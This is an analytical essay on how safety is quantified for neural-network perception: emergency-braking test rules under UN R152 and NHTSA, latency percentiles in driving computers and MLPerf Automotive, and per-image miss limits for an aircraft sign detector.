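*Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft national standard from the Australian Department of Infrastructure, reproduces the current text of UN Regulation 152. Under the regulation, an unloaded passenger car must avoid hitting a slower or stationary car, or a crossing pedestrian, at closing speeds up to 42 km/h, or 40 km/h at its maximum mass. Above these speeds the car may hit the target, but only at reduced speed. From 60 km/h, for example, it may hit a pedestrian at up to 35 km/h. In the calculation above, 42 km/h is also the speed at which the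 car must begin braking just as the pedestrian reaches its path. A car can therefore largely meet the UN rule without braking for people who have not yet stepped in front of it.

The required pedestrian tests take place in daylight. Germany proposed work on night-time pedestrian braking in September 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025).

Under paragraph 6.10 of the regulation, the tester performs each combination of target, speed and load twice. If one of the two runs fails, the tester may repeat it once, and the car passes that combination if the repeat succeeds. The car may also fail no more than 10% of all runs with car targets, 10% with pedestrian targets and 20% with bicycle targets.

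This rule allows few failures. The listed pedestrian tests for passenger cars use three speeds and two loads, for a total of six combinations and 12 runs. Because a failed run is repeated, one failure gives one failed run in 13 (7.7%), which is acceptable, while two give two in 14 (14.3%), which is too many. By the same calculation, a car may fail two runs in the car-to-car tests and three in the bicycle tests.

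The manufacturer must also work with the testers to analyse the cause of every failure. If the test set-up did not cause the failure, the testers may test at other speeds. This provision discourages a manufacturer from assuming that the permitted failures have no consequences.

The original version of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) had no provision for repeating a failed run and required cars to avoid pedestrians only up to 30 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) lists the changes proposed for the next supplement, which do not include the repeat rule.

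### How often good and bad systems pass

In their petitions to NHTSA, manufacturers suggested several ways to allow for failed runs. A car could pass by avoiding contact in five runs out of seven, much as in NHTSA's consumer rating programme, or in three out of five. A car that failed its first run could also pass by succeeding in the next three.

Suppose a system succeeds on each run with probability s, and the runs are independent. The binomial distribution then gives the chance of at least five successes in seven runs, or at least three successes in five runs.

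Under the UN repeat rule, the chance of passing one combination is s² + 2s²(1 − s). The first term covers two successes, and the second covers one failure followed by a successful repeat. The table gives the chance of passing under each rule.

| Success rate per run | 7 of 7 | At least 5 of 7 | At least 3 of 5 | First run, or next three | UN repeat rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |
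| 80% | 21.0% | 85.2% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 47.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| 95% | 69.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

A system that avoids the target in 95% of runs will almost always pass a test that requires five successes in seven runs, but a system that avoids it in only 80% of runs will also pass about 85% of the time. Requiring seven successes fails most of the 80% systems, but it also fails three in ten of the 95% systems. Seven runs are too few to tell these systems apart reliably, whatever the pass mark.

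The UN cap on failed runs partly offsets the leniency of the repeat rule. With the repeat rule alone, a system with an 80% success rate at every speed and load would pass all six pedestrian combinations 52% of the time. The cap cuts this to 23%. A system with a 95% success rate passes 86% of the time with the cap, compared with 54% if the rule allowed no failures in the 12 runs.

### From the track to the road

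Even a perfect score on a few runs supports only a weak claim. By the binomial bound from the first section, seven successes in seven runs show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 65%, and five in seven show only that it is at least 34%. Demonstrating the 99th percentile with the same confidence would take 299 runs without a failure, and the result would still apply only to the conditions on the track.

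Repeated runs measure how much the outcome varies when the same car meets the same target in nearly the same conditions, but failures on the road can have other causes. Suppose a network detects every standard mannequin but never recognises a person pushing a loaded cart, and such people make up 2% of the pedestrians in real emergencies. The car would pass all its runs, whether the test had seven or 299. On the road it would miss one pedestrian in 50 and so fail a 99th-percentile target. To find this fault, the regulator would need to test with more kinds of pedestrian.

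### The dispute over repeated runs

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, argued that NHTSA's existing brake standard, FMVSS 135, allows several runs because braking performance varies. NHTSA replied that those runs compensate for the human test driver, who normally needed three or four stops to achieve the brakes' best performance. In emergency braking tests, the car brakes by itself or a robot presses the pedal.

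This reply explains why the older standard is a poor precedent, but the braking system's performance still varies from run to run. In NHTSA's 2023 tests, one car following 12 m behind a braking vehicle at 80 km/h avoided contact in only two of five runs. A better argument against retries is that a driver on the road gets only one attempt. If the network sometimes detects a pedestrian too late, that variation is part of the risk, and taking the best of several runs would hide it.

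The Alliance also listed causes outside the car's software, including worn asphalt, clouds and tyre condition. It said that the grip of a road surface falls from about 0.98 at 2°C to 0.92 at 50°C, and that ambient conditions can change the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 m. NHTSA answered that several of these factors hardly change between runs on the same track, so repeating the test would not help. That is correct, but a manufacturer still has to design for the worst track and weather the rule permits.

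On feasibility, the Alliance pointed out that cars had failed more than 25% of pedestrian runs at only 16 km/h in NHTSA's tests, and that no car had avoided contact on every run at 65 km/h in the dark. NHTSA replied that these cars were not built to meet the new standard and that the law allows it to require better technology than manufacturers now sell. One car, priced below the market average, had avoided contact in all but three tests. Those three were among the five behind a braking vehicle, and in them the car hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. NHTSA also cited Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tests at 70 km/h with a stationary target, in which the share of vehicles that avoided contact on every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. These results show fast progress, but not that any car could pass every run in every condition.

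The Alliance further objected that NHTSA could keep testing a car until it failed once. A system that succeeds on 99% of runs has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100. To have a 95% chance of passing all 100, it needs a success rate of about 99.95%. A manufacturer that relied on counting clean runs would need about 5,800 in a row to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. NHTSA responded that the standard tests new hardware and that it would not use the procedure as an endurance test. This addresses the Alliance's concern about worn tyres, but even without wear, the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of runs.

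NHTSA expects manufacturers to build in a safety margin. A carmaker can measure the gap left in front of the target instead of just counting passes. If the gap averages 1.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, ordinary variation in tyres and brakes will almost never reduce it to zero. However, a carmaker cannot use the gaps in successful runs to predict a run in which the network fails to detect the target at all.

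### Low-speed contact and false braking

Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to permit contact at low speed, for example up to 10 km/h. This would raise the loss allowed in each run, whereas requiring only five passes in seven runs would lower the share of runs that must stay within the limit. NHTSA estimated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death a year. It valued this harm at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefits of the pedestrian requirements. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much false braking it would prevent, and the petitioners supplied no figures for that.

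They argued that a car can avoid all contact at high speed only by braking earlier, before the danger is clear. Volkswagen said that pedestrians often change course by themselves, and Toyota said that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do. The Alliance submitted a simulation in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction and a compliant car would have to respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver following behind could react.

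NHTSA called the predicted increase speculative. It had too little data to measure false braking, so it assumed the rate would stay the same as in current cars. It added that the rule's estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs, enough to outweigh some additional rear-end crashes. This is a reasonable answer about the total effect on safety, but nobody had measured the false-braking rate that NHTSA assumed would stay constant.

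The American standard includes two tests for false braking. In one the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. A single clean run of each would rule out, at 95% confidence, only false-braking rates above 78% in such situations. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to minimise false reactions and to demonstrate this in an assessment covering a list of scenarios. Neither rule limits how often a car may brake falsely per kilometre or per year. The UN regulation permits a switch that lets drivers turn the system off, while the American standard bans a control whose only purpose is to do so.

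NHTSA relies on investigations and recalls to address false braking that appears after sale, as it has in the past. The Alliance considered this unfair and compared false braking to the injuries from early high-powered airbags, which regulators addressed by changing the standard. NHTSA replied that those airbags had to inflate with dangerous force to meet the original standard, whereas false braking is an engineering failure that manufacturers can avoid. They disagree about whether better sensors and networks can reduce both missed and false braking by the deadline. If they can't, manufacturers will have to accept more false braking to pass the tests.

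### The proposed delay to 2031

On 17 January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) petitioned a federal appeals court to review the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers would have until September 2032.

NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier, the agency had cited rapid improvement as evidence that manufacturers could meet the 2029 date. NHTSA is now also asking the public for data on false braking, which both sides lacked in 2024. Its announcement lists no change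 to the no-contact requirement or to the treatment of repeated runs.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, objected the same day. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, its president, Chase (2026), called the extension "an unnecessary delay" and urged NHTSA not to weaken the rule. She noted that 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking and that the industry had more than five years to comply. She also found the decision hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up deployment of self-driving cars, which also use automatic braking.

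Many of the systems counted in the 90% figure cannot yet pass the new tests, so the figure does not refute NHTSA's reason for the delay. But if each model year of compliant cars would save about 362 lives over its time on the road, in line with NHTSA's annual estimate for a fully compliant fleet, two model years without the requirement would lead to about 720 more deaths. The number would be lower if many manufacturers met the standard early.

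## Driving computers: response time at the 99.9th percentile

In a track test of emergency braking, it is hard to tell a detection that came too late from a missed one, because the car hits the target either way. Engineers who choose a car's computer can tell them apart because they can time each step. The loss they measure is the delay, in milliseconds, from when the camera takes an image to when the computer produces its output.

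During that delay the car keeps moving. If it travels at v metres per second, the delay is L seconds and the brakes decelerate it at a metres per second squared, it needs

v²/(2a) + vL

metres to stop. At 50 km/h and 9 m/s², braking alone takes 10.7 m. Suppose the camera photographs a pedestrian 12.5 m ahead. With a delay of 0.1 seconds the car stops about 0.4 m short. With 0.2 seconds it hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h, even though the network detected the pedestrian correctly in both cases.

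The tolerable delay depends on the situation. In *COLA*, Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023) lengthened the delay in several driving scenarios until the car crashed. A car following 10 m behind another at 35 km/h could tolerate a delay of 411 ms when the car in front braked suddenly. When a hidden road user cut in 3.9 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 km/h, the limit was about 160 ms.

### Why running time varies

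The core of a typical image network performs the same number of multiplications on every image of a given size, so its running time is fairly stable. The later processing steps vary more, because many detectors propose regions that might contain an object and then sort through the proposals, which takes longer in a crowded scene.

Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed eleven programs used in self-driving systems, seven of them neural networks. In Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that may contain objects, post-processing time had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of objects detected. Heavy simulated rain made this detector slightly faster because fewer regions looked like objects. LaneNet, which finds lane markings, took 82 ms on average. More than 95% of its runs took less than 160 ms, but the slowest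 took about 340 ms.

Running time also depends on which other programs are using the processor and memory. YOLOv3 is a detector whose running time hardly depends on the scene. The standard deviation of its running time was 2% of the mean when it ran alone and 15% when another network shared the computer. When the researchers ran three vision programs together and merged their results, the merged result took 773 ms on average and more than 10 seconds at worst. This was a prototype on a development board, so production cars should do much better, but their programs also have to share hardware.

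In newer driving models that reason in words, response time also varies with the length of the text they generate. *FactorDrive* (2026) reports a mean of 3.46 seconds per decision for one such model on a powerful data-centre processor.

### Injecting delay into a driving network

In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) measured how much delay an end-to-end driving network could tolerate. Such a network turns camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. They tested four versions in the CARLA driving simulator, combining two training methods with two image resolutions. Each version made 12 runs per delay setting, covering two routes in each of two towns at three traffic densities. To imitate a slow computer, the simulator kept applying the previous command for up to 200 ms before switching to the new one.

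With delays of up to 100 ms, the four versions completed 92% to 100% of their runs and collided in 0% to 25%. At 150 ms, collisions rose sharply. One full-resolution version still completed 11 of its 12 runs but collided in seven. It crossed lane markings about 67 times per run, up from ten at 100 ms. At 200 ms, the versions completed at most one run in 12 and collided in 83% to 100%.

The collapse at 200 ms is too large to be chance, but the evidence that 100 ms is safe is weak. By the binomial bound, completing all 12 runs shows with 95% confidence only that the true completion rate is at least 78%. For delays of 100 ms and more, Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay. At 200 ms the car therefore received commands later and less often, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

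The 150 ms limit is not universal. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) drove a full-size vehicle at up to 4 m/s (14 km/h) with a model whose delay was about 0.8 seconds. The vehicle completed all three trips with one second of added delay and failed both trips with two. Besides driving slowly, it used fresh measurements of its own motion to follow the latest planned path, rather than repeating old commands. In *SWIFT* (2026), the driving score of a simulated car that repeated old commands fell to 50 at a delay of 500 ms and to 11 at 1,000 ms.

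### Why the mean is a poor requirement

Suppose a designer sets a limit of 150 ms. A computer that takes 60 ms for 99.5% of images and 200 ms for the rest has a mean of only 60.7 ms, but at ten images a second it exceeds the limit every 20 seconds on average. As with the position errors in the first section, the 99th percentile (60 ms) doesn't show the problem either, but the 99.9th (200 ms) does.

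A single late image is much less dangerous than a constant delay of the same length. Weng and Yun kept the delay constant within each run and left the effect of a varying delay for later work, so their results do not show how many late images a car can tolerate. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a varying delay in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*. They simulated UniAD, a network that handles detection, prediction and planning, first at fixed rates and then with the delay each image actually caused.

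With its real delays, UniAD averaged 2.31 decisions a second and got a driving score of 30.7. At a steady rate of one decision a second, it scored 32.9. Scores at neighbouring steady rates varied by up to about two points with no clear pattern, so the exact difference is uncertain. But if the average decision rate were all that mattered, UniAD should have scored about 34 with its real delays.

### MLPerf Automotive

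MLPerf Automotive, a public benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives chip suppliers a common way to report these delays to carmakers, which they previously lacked. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic et al., 2025) describes the benchmark's first full version, which measures how quickly a computer runs five specified models. A program sends inputs to the computer and records how long each answer takes. Depending on the mode, it sends the next input as soon as the last answer arrives or sends inputs at a fixed rate, such as 15 a second.

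The submitter reports a high percentile of the delay instead of the mean, and may speed up the model only if the model keeps nearly all of its original accuracy.

| Model | Task | Percentile of delay | Share of original accuracy to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Finding objects in one large image | 99.9th | 99.9% |
| DeepLabv3+ | Labelling every pixel | 99.9th | 99.9% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | Locating objects in 3D from six cameras | 99.9th | 99% |
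| UniAD | End-to-end driving | 99.9th | 99% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Dashboard assistant | 90th | 95% |

The accuracy requirement matters because a developer can cut the delay by shrinking the images. In Weng and Yun's experiment, a version with three-quarter resolution and a 50 ms delay ran 42 red lights in 12 runs, while a full-resolution version with a 100 ms delay ran 14.

Shojaei and colleagues wanted a percentile high enough to capture occasional slow responses, since a driving computer may have to act within milliseconds in an emergency. They chose the 99.9th as a compromise with testing time, because it lets a submitter finish in about a day, whereas a stricter requirement could take weeks. This is consistent with the sample-size formula in the first section, which requires about ten times as many cases for the 99.99th percentile as for the 99.9th. They chose the 90th percentile for the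 language model because they did not consider its task safety-critical.

The choice therefore reflects what suppliers can feasibly measure and does not establish that one late image in 1,000 is safe. At ten images a second, a computer that just meets a limit at the 99.9th percentile is late 36 times an hour. The benchmark lets a carmaker compare computers, but the carmaker still has to decide how short the delay must be.

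In the group's own tests on a data-centre processor, SSD had a mean delay of 73 to 78 ms, a 99th percentile of 96 to 102 ms and a 99.9th percentile of 102 to 107 ms. Both percentiles were considerably higher than the mean on that system, but choosing between them made little difference. The gap could be larger in a car, where many programs run at once.

A benchmark of a model also omits delays elsewhere in the car. Huang and colleagues measured six driving models on their vehicle against a limit of 1.2 seconds. Five met the limit on running time alone, but only three met it at the 95th percentile of the full delay from camera to finished plan. One model, DriveVA, ran in 1.03 seconds, but its median full delay was 1.50 seconds because of image conversion and waiting for the next frame.

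On a 143 m route, the three models that met the limit finished 14 of 15 trips, and two that missed it finished none of ten. One of those two, DriveVA, was late on every plan, so delay is a plausible cause of its failures. The other missed the limit by only 4 ms, too little to explain why it never finished.

### How percentiles combine across stages

A driving computer often runs a chain of programs in which one detects objects, another predicts their movements and a third plans a path. Suppose a chain has five stages and each meets its own deadline for 99% of images. If the stages are independent, all five meet their deadlines for 0.99⁵ = 95.1% of images. If they are not independent, the figure can be as low as 95%, when the stages are late for different images, or as high as 99%, when they are all late for the same images. Each stage must therefore meet its deadline for 99.8% of images to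 guarantee 99% for the chain when the dependence between stages is unknown.

A chain can still finish on time when one stage is late, because another may have finished early. Designers who want to allow for this need the percentile of the total delay. As the first section noted, percentiles do not add, and for delays the sum can be too high or too low. Suppose each of the five stages normally takes 10 ms and sometimes takes 30 ms:

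- If each stage is slow for 2% of images, its 99th percentile is 30 ms, and the five add up to 150 ms. With independent stages, two or more are slow for only about 0.4% of images, so the chain's 99th percentile is 70 ms.
- If each stage is slow for 0.9% of images, its 99th percentile is 10 ms, and the five add up to 50 ms. The chain's 99th percentile is still 70 ms, because at least one stage is slow for about 4.4% of images.
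- If each stage is slow for 2% of images and they are always slow together, the chain's 99th percentile is the full 150 ms.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework*, found that the sum was usually too high for the programs they studied, because different stages were rarely slow for the same image. They simulated a computer that divides its processing units among 14 driving and display programs, with a limit on total delay of 80 to 100 ms. When each program had a rigid time budget set at its 80th percentile, 8.1% of tasks missed their deadlines. The share fell to 6.0% when budgets were set lower, at the 60th percentile, but unused time was passed along the chain.

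The researchers then compared their scheduler, ADS-Tile, with one that constantly redistributes all the tiles among waiting programs. Each redistribution briefly stops work, and these pauses add up. Under medium load and a 90 ms limit, ADS-Tile needed 300 tiles to meet the limit and the other scheduler needed 440. Under heavy load and an 80 ms limit, the other scheduler missed the limit even with more than 500 tiles, while ADS-Tile met it with 430. Under light load, however, ADS-Tile needed more tiles than the other scheduler, 260 instead of 225.

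As the researchers added tiles, the other scheduler's 99th-percentile delay for driving tasks fell from 130 to 30 ms. ADS-Tile reserves tiles for urgent work, so its delay stayed close to the limit. Zhang and colleagues consider a predictable delay within the limit more valuable than a shorter one. But a car at 50 km/h travels almost a metre less in 30 ms than in 100 ms, and a percentile target does not reflect that difference.

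They also defend allowing some late results. They argue that a separate backup system can bring the car to a controlled stop, and that limited hardware is better used for redundant programs than for preventing every delay. This is reasonable if the backup reacts soon enough. The study simulated the computer's timing but not the car's motion, so it cannot show how many of the remaining late results would lead to a crash.

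### When late images cluster

Dense traffic can slow several stages at once. Liu, Wang and Zhao found that total delay in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, rose with the number of vehicles nearby. In heavy traffic, prediction took up to 1.5 times as long and planning up to 1.8 times as long. The system also often has less time to react in such traffic, because other road users are closer.

Ji and colleagues found a more direct link between danger and delay in UniAD. When one of its modules detects a possible collision, the network runs an extra step that takes more than 150 ms to adjust the planned path. The network therefore tends to be slowest when there is an obstacle ahead. Removing that module raised the driving score by 17%, although the car lost the information it provided.

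A percentile over all images can hide this pattern. If 5% of a car's images come from dense traffic, and the computer is late for 2% of those and no others, it meets its time limit at the 99.9th percentile overall but only at the 98th in dense traffic.

The target also doesn't account for whether late images are consecutive. If the 36 late images an hour occurred independently, three in a row would happen about once in 28,000 hours of driving. If each late image instead had a 50% chance of being followed by another, runs of three or more would occur four or five times an hour, even though the 99.9th percentile would be the same. These runs matter because many systems react to a new object only after detecting it in several images, and a run can delay all of those detections.

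A carmaker could set a separate percentile target for dense traffic and also limit how many images the computer processes late in any one second. Testing the percentile target requires thousands of independent cases from dense traffic, and successive images from one traffic jam are not independent. Testing the limit requires test-drive data with the images in their original order, because shuffling them would break up runs of late images.

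Designers can also make the computer do less when time is short. Liu, Wang and Zhao modified Apollo so that, when a deadline approached, it predicted the movements of obstacles within 20 m first and planned over a shorter distance. This and changes to how programs shared the processor cut the mean delay from 74 to 52 ms and the worst from 203 to 124 ms, and avoided 93% of the crashes in their simulated tests. They did not apply the shortcut to detection, because a detector that skips part of its work might miss an obstacle.

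## An airport sign detector: from failures per flight to misses per image

Many camera systems wait for several detections of an object before they react, so missing it in one image does little harm. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center uses this to turn a limit on failures per flight into a limit on misses per image. His example is an aircraft emergency braking system whose neural network detects No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. The system must fail to confirm at most one sign in 5,000, but the network can miss the sign in up to about one image in eight. The network's limit assumes that misses in successive images are independent, which Pai acknowledges is not true.

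### Quantitative safety objectives

A quantitative safety objective is an upper limit on the average probability of a harmful event, usually per flight or per flight hour. The limit is lower for more severe events. Engineers divide it among the parts of the aircraft using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the event.

Until now, such limits have applied only to hardware. Electronic parts fail at random, at rates engineers can estimate. A conventional program doesn't wear out, and if it contains an error, it gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same input. Aviation's software guidelines therefore deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Instead, they define development assurance levels, which require a stricter development process for software whose failure would do more harm.

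A trained network also gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. Pai argues that it can still have a failure probability, because the images vary. Its long-run failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the images it gets wrong. The same sum would work for a conventional program. But programmers are supposed to find and remove errors, whereas a network's developer expects it to get some unfamiliar images wrong even after careful training. Pai expects regulators to require both a development assurance level and a numerical objective for learned components.

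Aviation has not settled on this approach. Industry committees were still drafting their standard when Pai wrote. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues instead use structured arguments about safety to make their case for a learned runway-alignment system.

### From flight hours to a single sign

Pai adapted a system that Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues designed in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, the network processes each image, and conventional software counts the detections and determines whether to warn the crew. Pai considers only the warning, not the automatic braking. The pilots still look for signs themselves, so a missing warning removes a backup and counts as a "minor" failure, meaning it slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases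 the crew's workload.

The limit for one sign follows in three steps:

1. US guidance allows a minor failure with a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Over an average flight of four hours, that is 4 × 10⁻³ per flight.
2. The fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, a tenth of this, to signs that the learned component fails to confirm.
3. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

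Pai writes the result as a limit per taxi operation, but because it has been halved, it is in effect a limit per sign. As with the exceedance probabilities in the first section, the halving is valid even if the two signs tend to be missed together.

The software bases its decision on 12 images, a number that depends on the aircraft's speed and how far away the network can detect a sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 66 m to stop. The network has to detect signs from up to 85 m away, which leaves 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for the decision. At ten images a second, that is enough time for 12 images.

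### Six detections out of twelve

Pai's software confirms a sign if at least six of the 12 images contain a detection, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of losing the sign is

Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, with i running from 7 to 12.

At p = 0.124, exactly seven misses contribute 1.84 × 10⁻⁴ to the chance of losing a sign, eight contribute 0.16 × 10⁻⁴, and nine or more contribute 0.01 × 10⁻⁴. The total, 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, equals the objective. Pai then tightens the requirement to 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the chance to 0.5 × 10⁻⁴, a quarter of the objective.

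The tolerable miss rate depends heavily on how many detections the software requires. The formula gives these limits for an objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴:

| Detections required | Highest tolerable miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0.0017% |
| 7 of 12 | 8.3% |
| 6 of 12 | 12.4% |
| 5 of 12 | 17% |
| 1 of 12 | 49% |

Requiring fewer detections makes false warnings more likely. Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 10% of images that contain none, with errors again independent from image to image. Six or more false detections then occur in 0.05% of 12-image windows, and five or more in 0.43%, about eight times as often. Pai leaves false detections to later work and assumes that nothing on the airfield resembles a No Entry sign. He admits that this makes his requirements too optimistic.

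Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five detections and a miss rate of up to 19% using the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial best when events are rare. Under the binomial formula, the chance of losing a sign with those settings is 4.0 × 10⁻⁴. That is twice Pai's objective, or the full allocation before he halved it.

The whole system must confirm 99.98% of signs, but if the independence assumption holds, the network's developer only has to control an average, the share of images missed. A component therefore doesn't need its own percentile target when the system combines many of its outputs and their errors are independent.

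### When one sign defeats every image

The 12 images show the same sign in the same light, from positions about 1.5 m apart. If the paint has faded or fog hides the sign, the network may miss it in all of them. In the extreme case, the network detects a sign in all 12 images or in none, so a miss rate of 0.124 per image means the system also misses 12.4% of signs, about 600 times the objective.

A report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean distinguishes two kinds of error. Some occur at isolated points, where changing a single pixel might correct the output, so an error on one image is little help in predicting an error on the next. Others occur where the network had little training data or the task is harder, and these tend to affect several images in a row. Like the National Academies committee, the report recommends checking errors separately under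 different operating conditions.

Evidence from road scenes suggests that runs of misses are common. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a detector's internal signals to predict whether it will miss an object. The monitor predicted misses one step ahead as well as it recognised current ones. It was only modestly worse up to 1.5 seconds ahead, which is longer than the sign detector's whole window. The labels recorded only that the detector had missed something in a frame, so the misses in some of these runs may be of different objects.

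Even weak dependence between misses invalidates the calculation. Suppose each sign has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a common model for proportions) with a mean of 10%. The more these rates vary from sign to sign, the higher the correlation between misses in two images of the same sign.

| Correlation between two images | Chance of losing a sign | Multiple of the objective |
|---|---|---|
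| 0 | 0.005% | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.018% | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.044% | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.81% | 41 |
| 1 | 10% | 500 |

Tightening the miss rate from 12.4% to 10% compensates for a correlation of 0.01 but not 0.02. A correlation that small would be easy to overlook in test data.

A few signs that are very hard to detect can have the same effect. If the network misses 5% of images of ordinary signs, but 1% of signs are so faded that it never detects them, its overall miss rate is just under 6%, well within the requirement. The system still fails to detect at least 1% of signs, 50 times the objective. Crews based at an airport with a faded sign could also go without a warning every time they taxied past it, even if the fleet as a whole rarely encountered such signs.

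### Pai's defence of the assumption

Pai states that the images form a correlated sequence and that the condition of independence "is not met". He defends using the binomial model to set requirements, but not to verify them. Developers must test the finished component on realistic, dependent image sequences, and the component must meet both the per-sign and per-image limits. A detector that never detects faded signs would fail the per-sign limit if the test included enough of them.

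This defence holds for the final verification, but it does not justify the link between the two limits. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the objective "by construction", and that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. But the construction assumes independence, and without it the limit per image is neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting the objective. The example with 1% faded signs meets the limit per image but misses the objective by a factor of 50. A detector that missed every second image of every sign would have a miss rate of 50% and still confirm them all.

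The two limits also need different amounts of data. For the limit per image, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the gap between a measured average and the true one without assuming a particular distribution:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai sets the tolerated gap ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and the chance δ of a larger gap to 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent images. He notes that this number is pessimistic, and a normal approximation would reduce it to about 6,800.

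By the formula in the first section, demonstrating the per-sign limit with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a failure. If a developer collected the 26,393 images as complete approaches, they would make up only about 2,200 approaches. Even if the system confirmed every sign, this would show only that it loses fewer than 0.14% of signs, which is about seven times the limit.

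### A car argument that gives no credit for extra images

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) avoids the independence assumption. It considers a simplified car that drives at constant speed and must stop for stationary objects. The car brakes as soon as a single distance estimate falls below a threshold, so it hits an object only if every estimate in the last stretch before the braking point is too high.

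Because they knew little about how errors in successive images were related, they assumed the worst case. The chance that all the estimates fail can't be greater than the chance that any particular one fails, so they used the smallest of these individual chances as the bound. Adding images did not by itself lower the bound. In their example, the car meets fewer than one object per 100 km and fails on the best image with a probability below 0.001. Multiplying the two limits gives fewer than one collision per 100,000 km.

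Both limits come from finite data, so each has a chance of being wrong, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues add these chances together. For a stricter target of one collision per million km, they limit both the failure probability and the number of objects per km to 0.001. If the true values were half those limits, a developer would need 15,922 perception samples and about 26,500 km of road data to have an 80% chance of showing that each limit holds, with 90% confidence in both together.

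They used independence only to show that a car is unsafe. Errors in neighbouring images usually go together, so assuming independence is optimistic. A car that misses its target even under that assumption can't be considered safe. Suppose the car in the first example gets three images of each object, each with the same failure probability, and meets exactly one object per 100 km. The pessimistic argument proves the car safe if that probability is below 0.1%, and the optimistic one proves it unsafe only if the probability is above 10%, since 0.1³ = 0.001. Between those values, the developer has to measure how strongly the errors are related.

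The same caution would make the sign detector's target much stricter. By Markov's inequality, the chance of seven or more misses is at most 12p/7, however the misses are related. Keeping this bound below 2 × 10⁻⁴ requires a miss rate p of about 0.012% per image, about a thousandth of Pai's 12.4%.

### A car argument dominated by 67 images

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, took a position closer to Pai's. They studied a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h and uses lidar to detect it ten times a second. The tracking software forgets the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. Using simulation and a physical model, they calculated that a crash could then occur if braking was interrupted for 0.48 seconds, which takes five more misses. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses in an approach of at most 55 frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception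 in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses this scenario for a camera-based detector.

To be cautious, Salay and colleagues counted any 14 misses as a crash, even if they were scattered and the tracker would have bridged the gaps. They also allowed for sampling error by replacing each measured miss rate with the upper end of a 99% confidence interval, then applied the binomial formula separately to crowded and uncrowded scenes.

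| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper bound | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrowded | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.21% |

Crowded scenes made up about 4% of the total but contributed almost 90% of the estimated risk, even though their measured miss rate was the lower of the two, because the sample was small. At a miss rate of 4.5%, the chance of 14 misses would be about one in ten million, and raising the rate to 11% multiplies that chance by about 20,000. A crash that requires many misses is very unlikely when the miss rate is low, but its estimated probability is extremely sensitive to errors in that rate.

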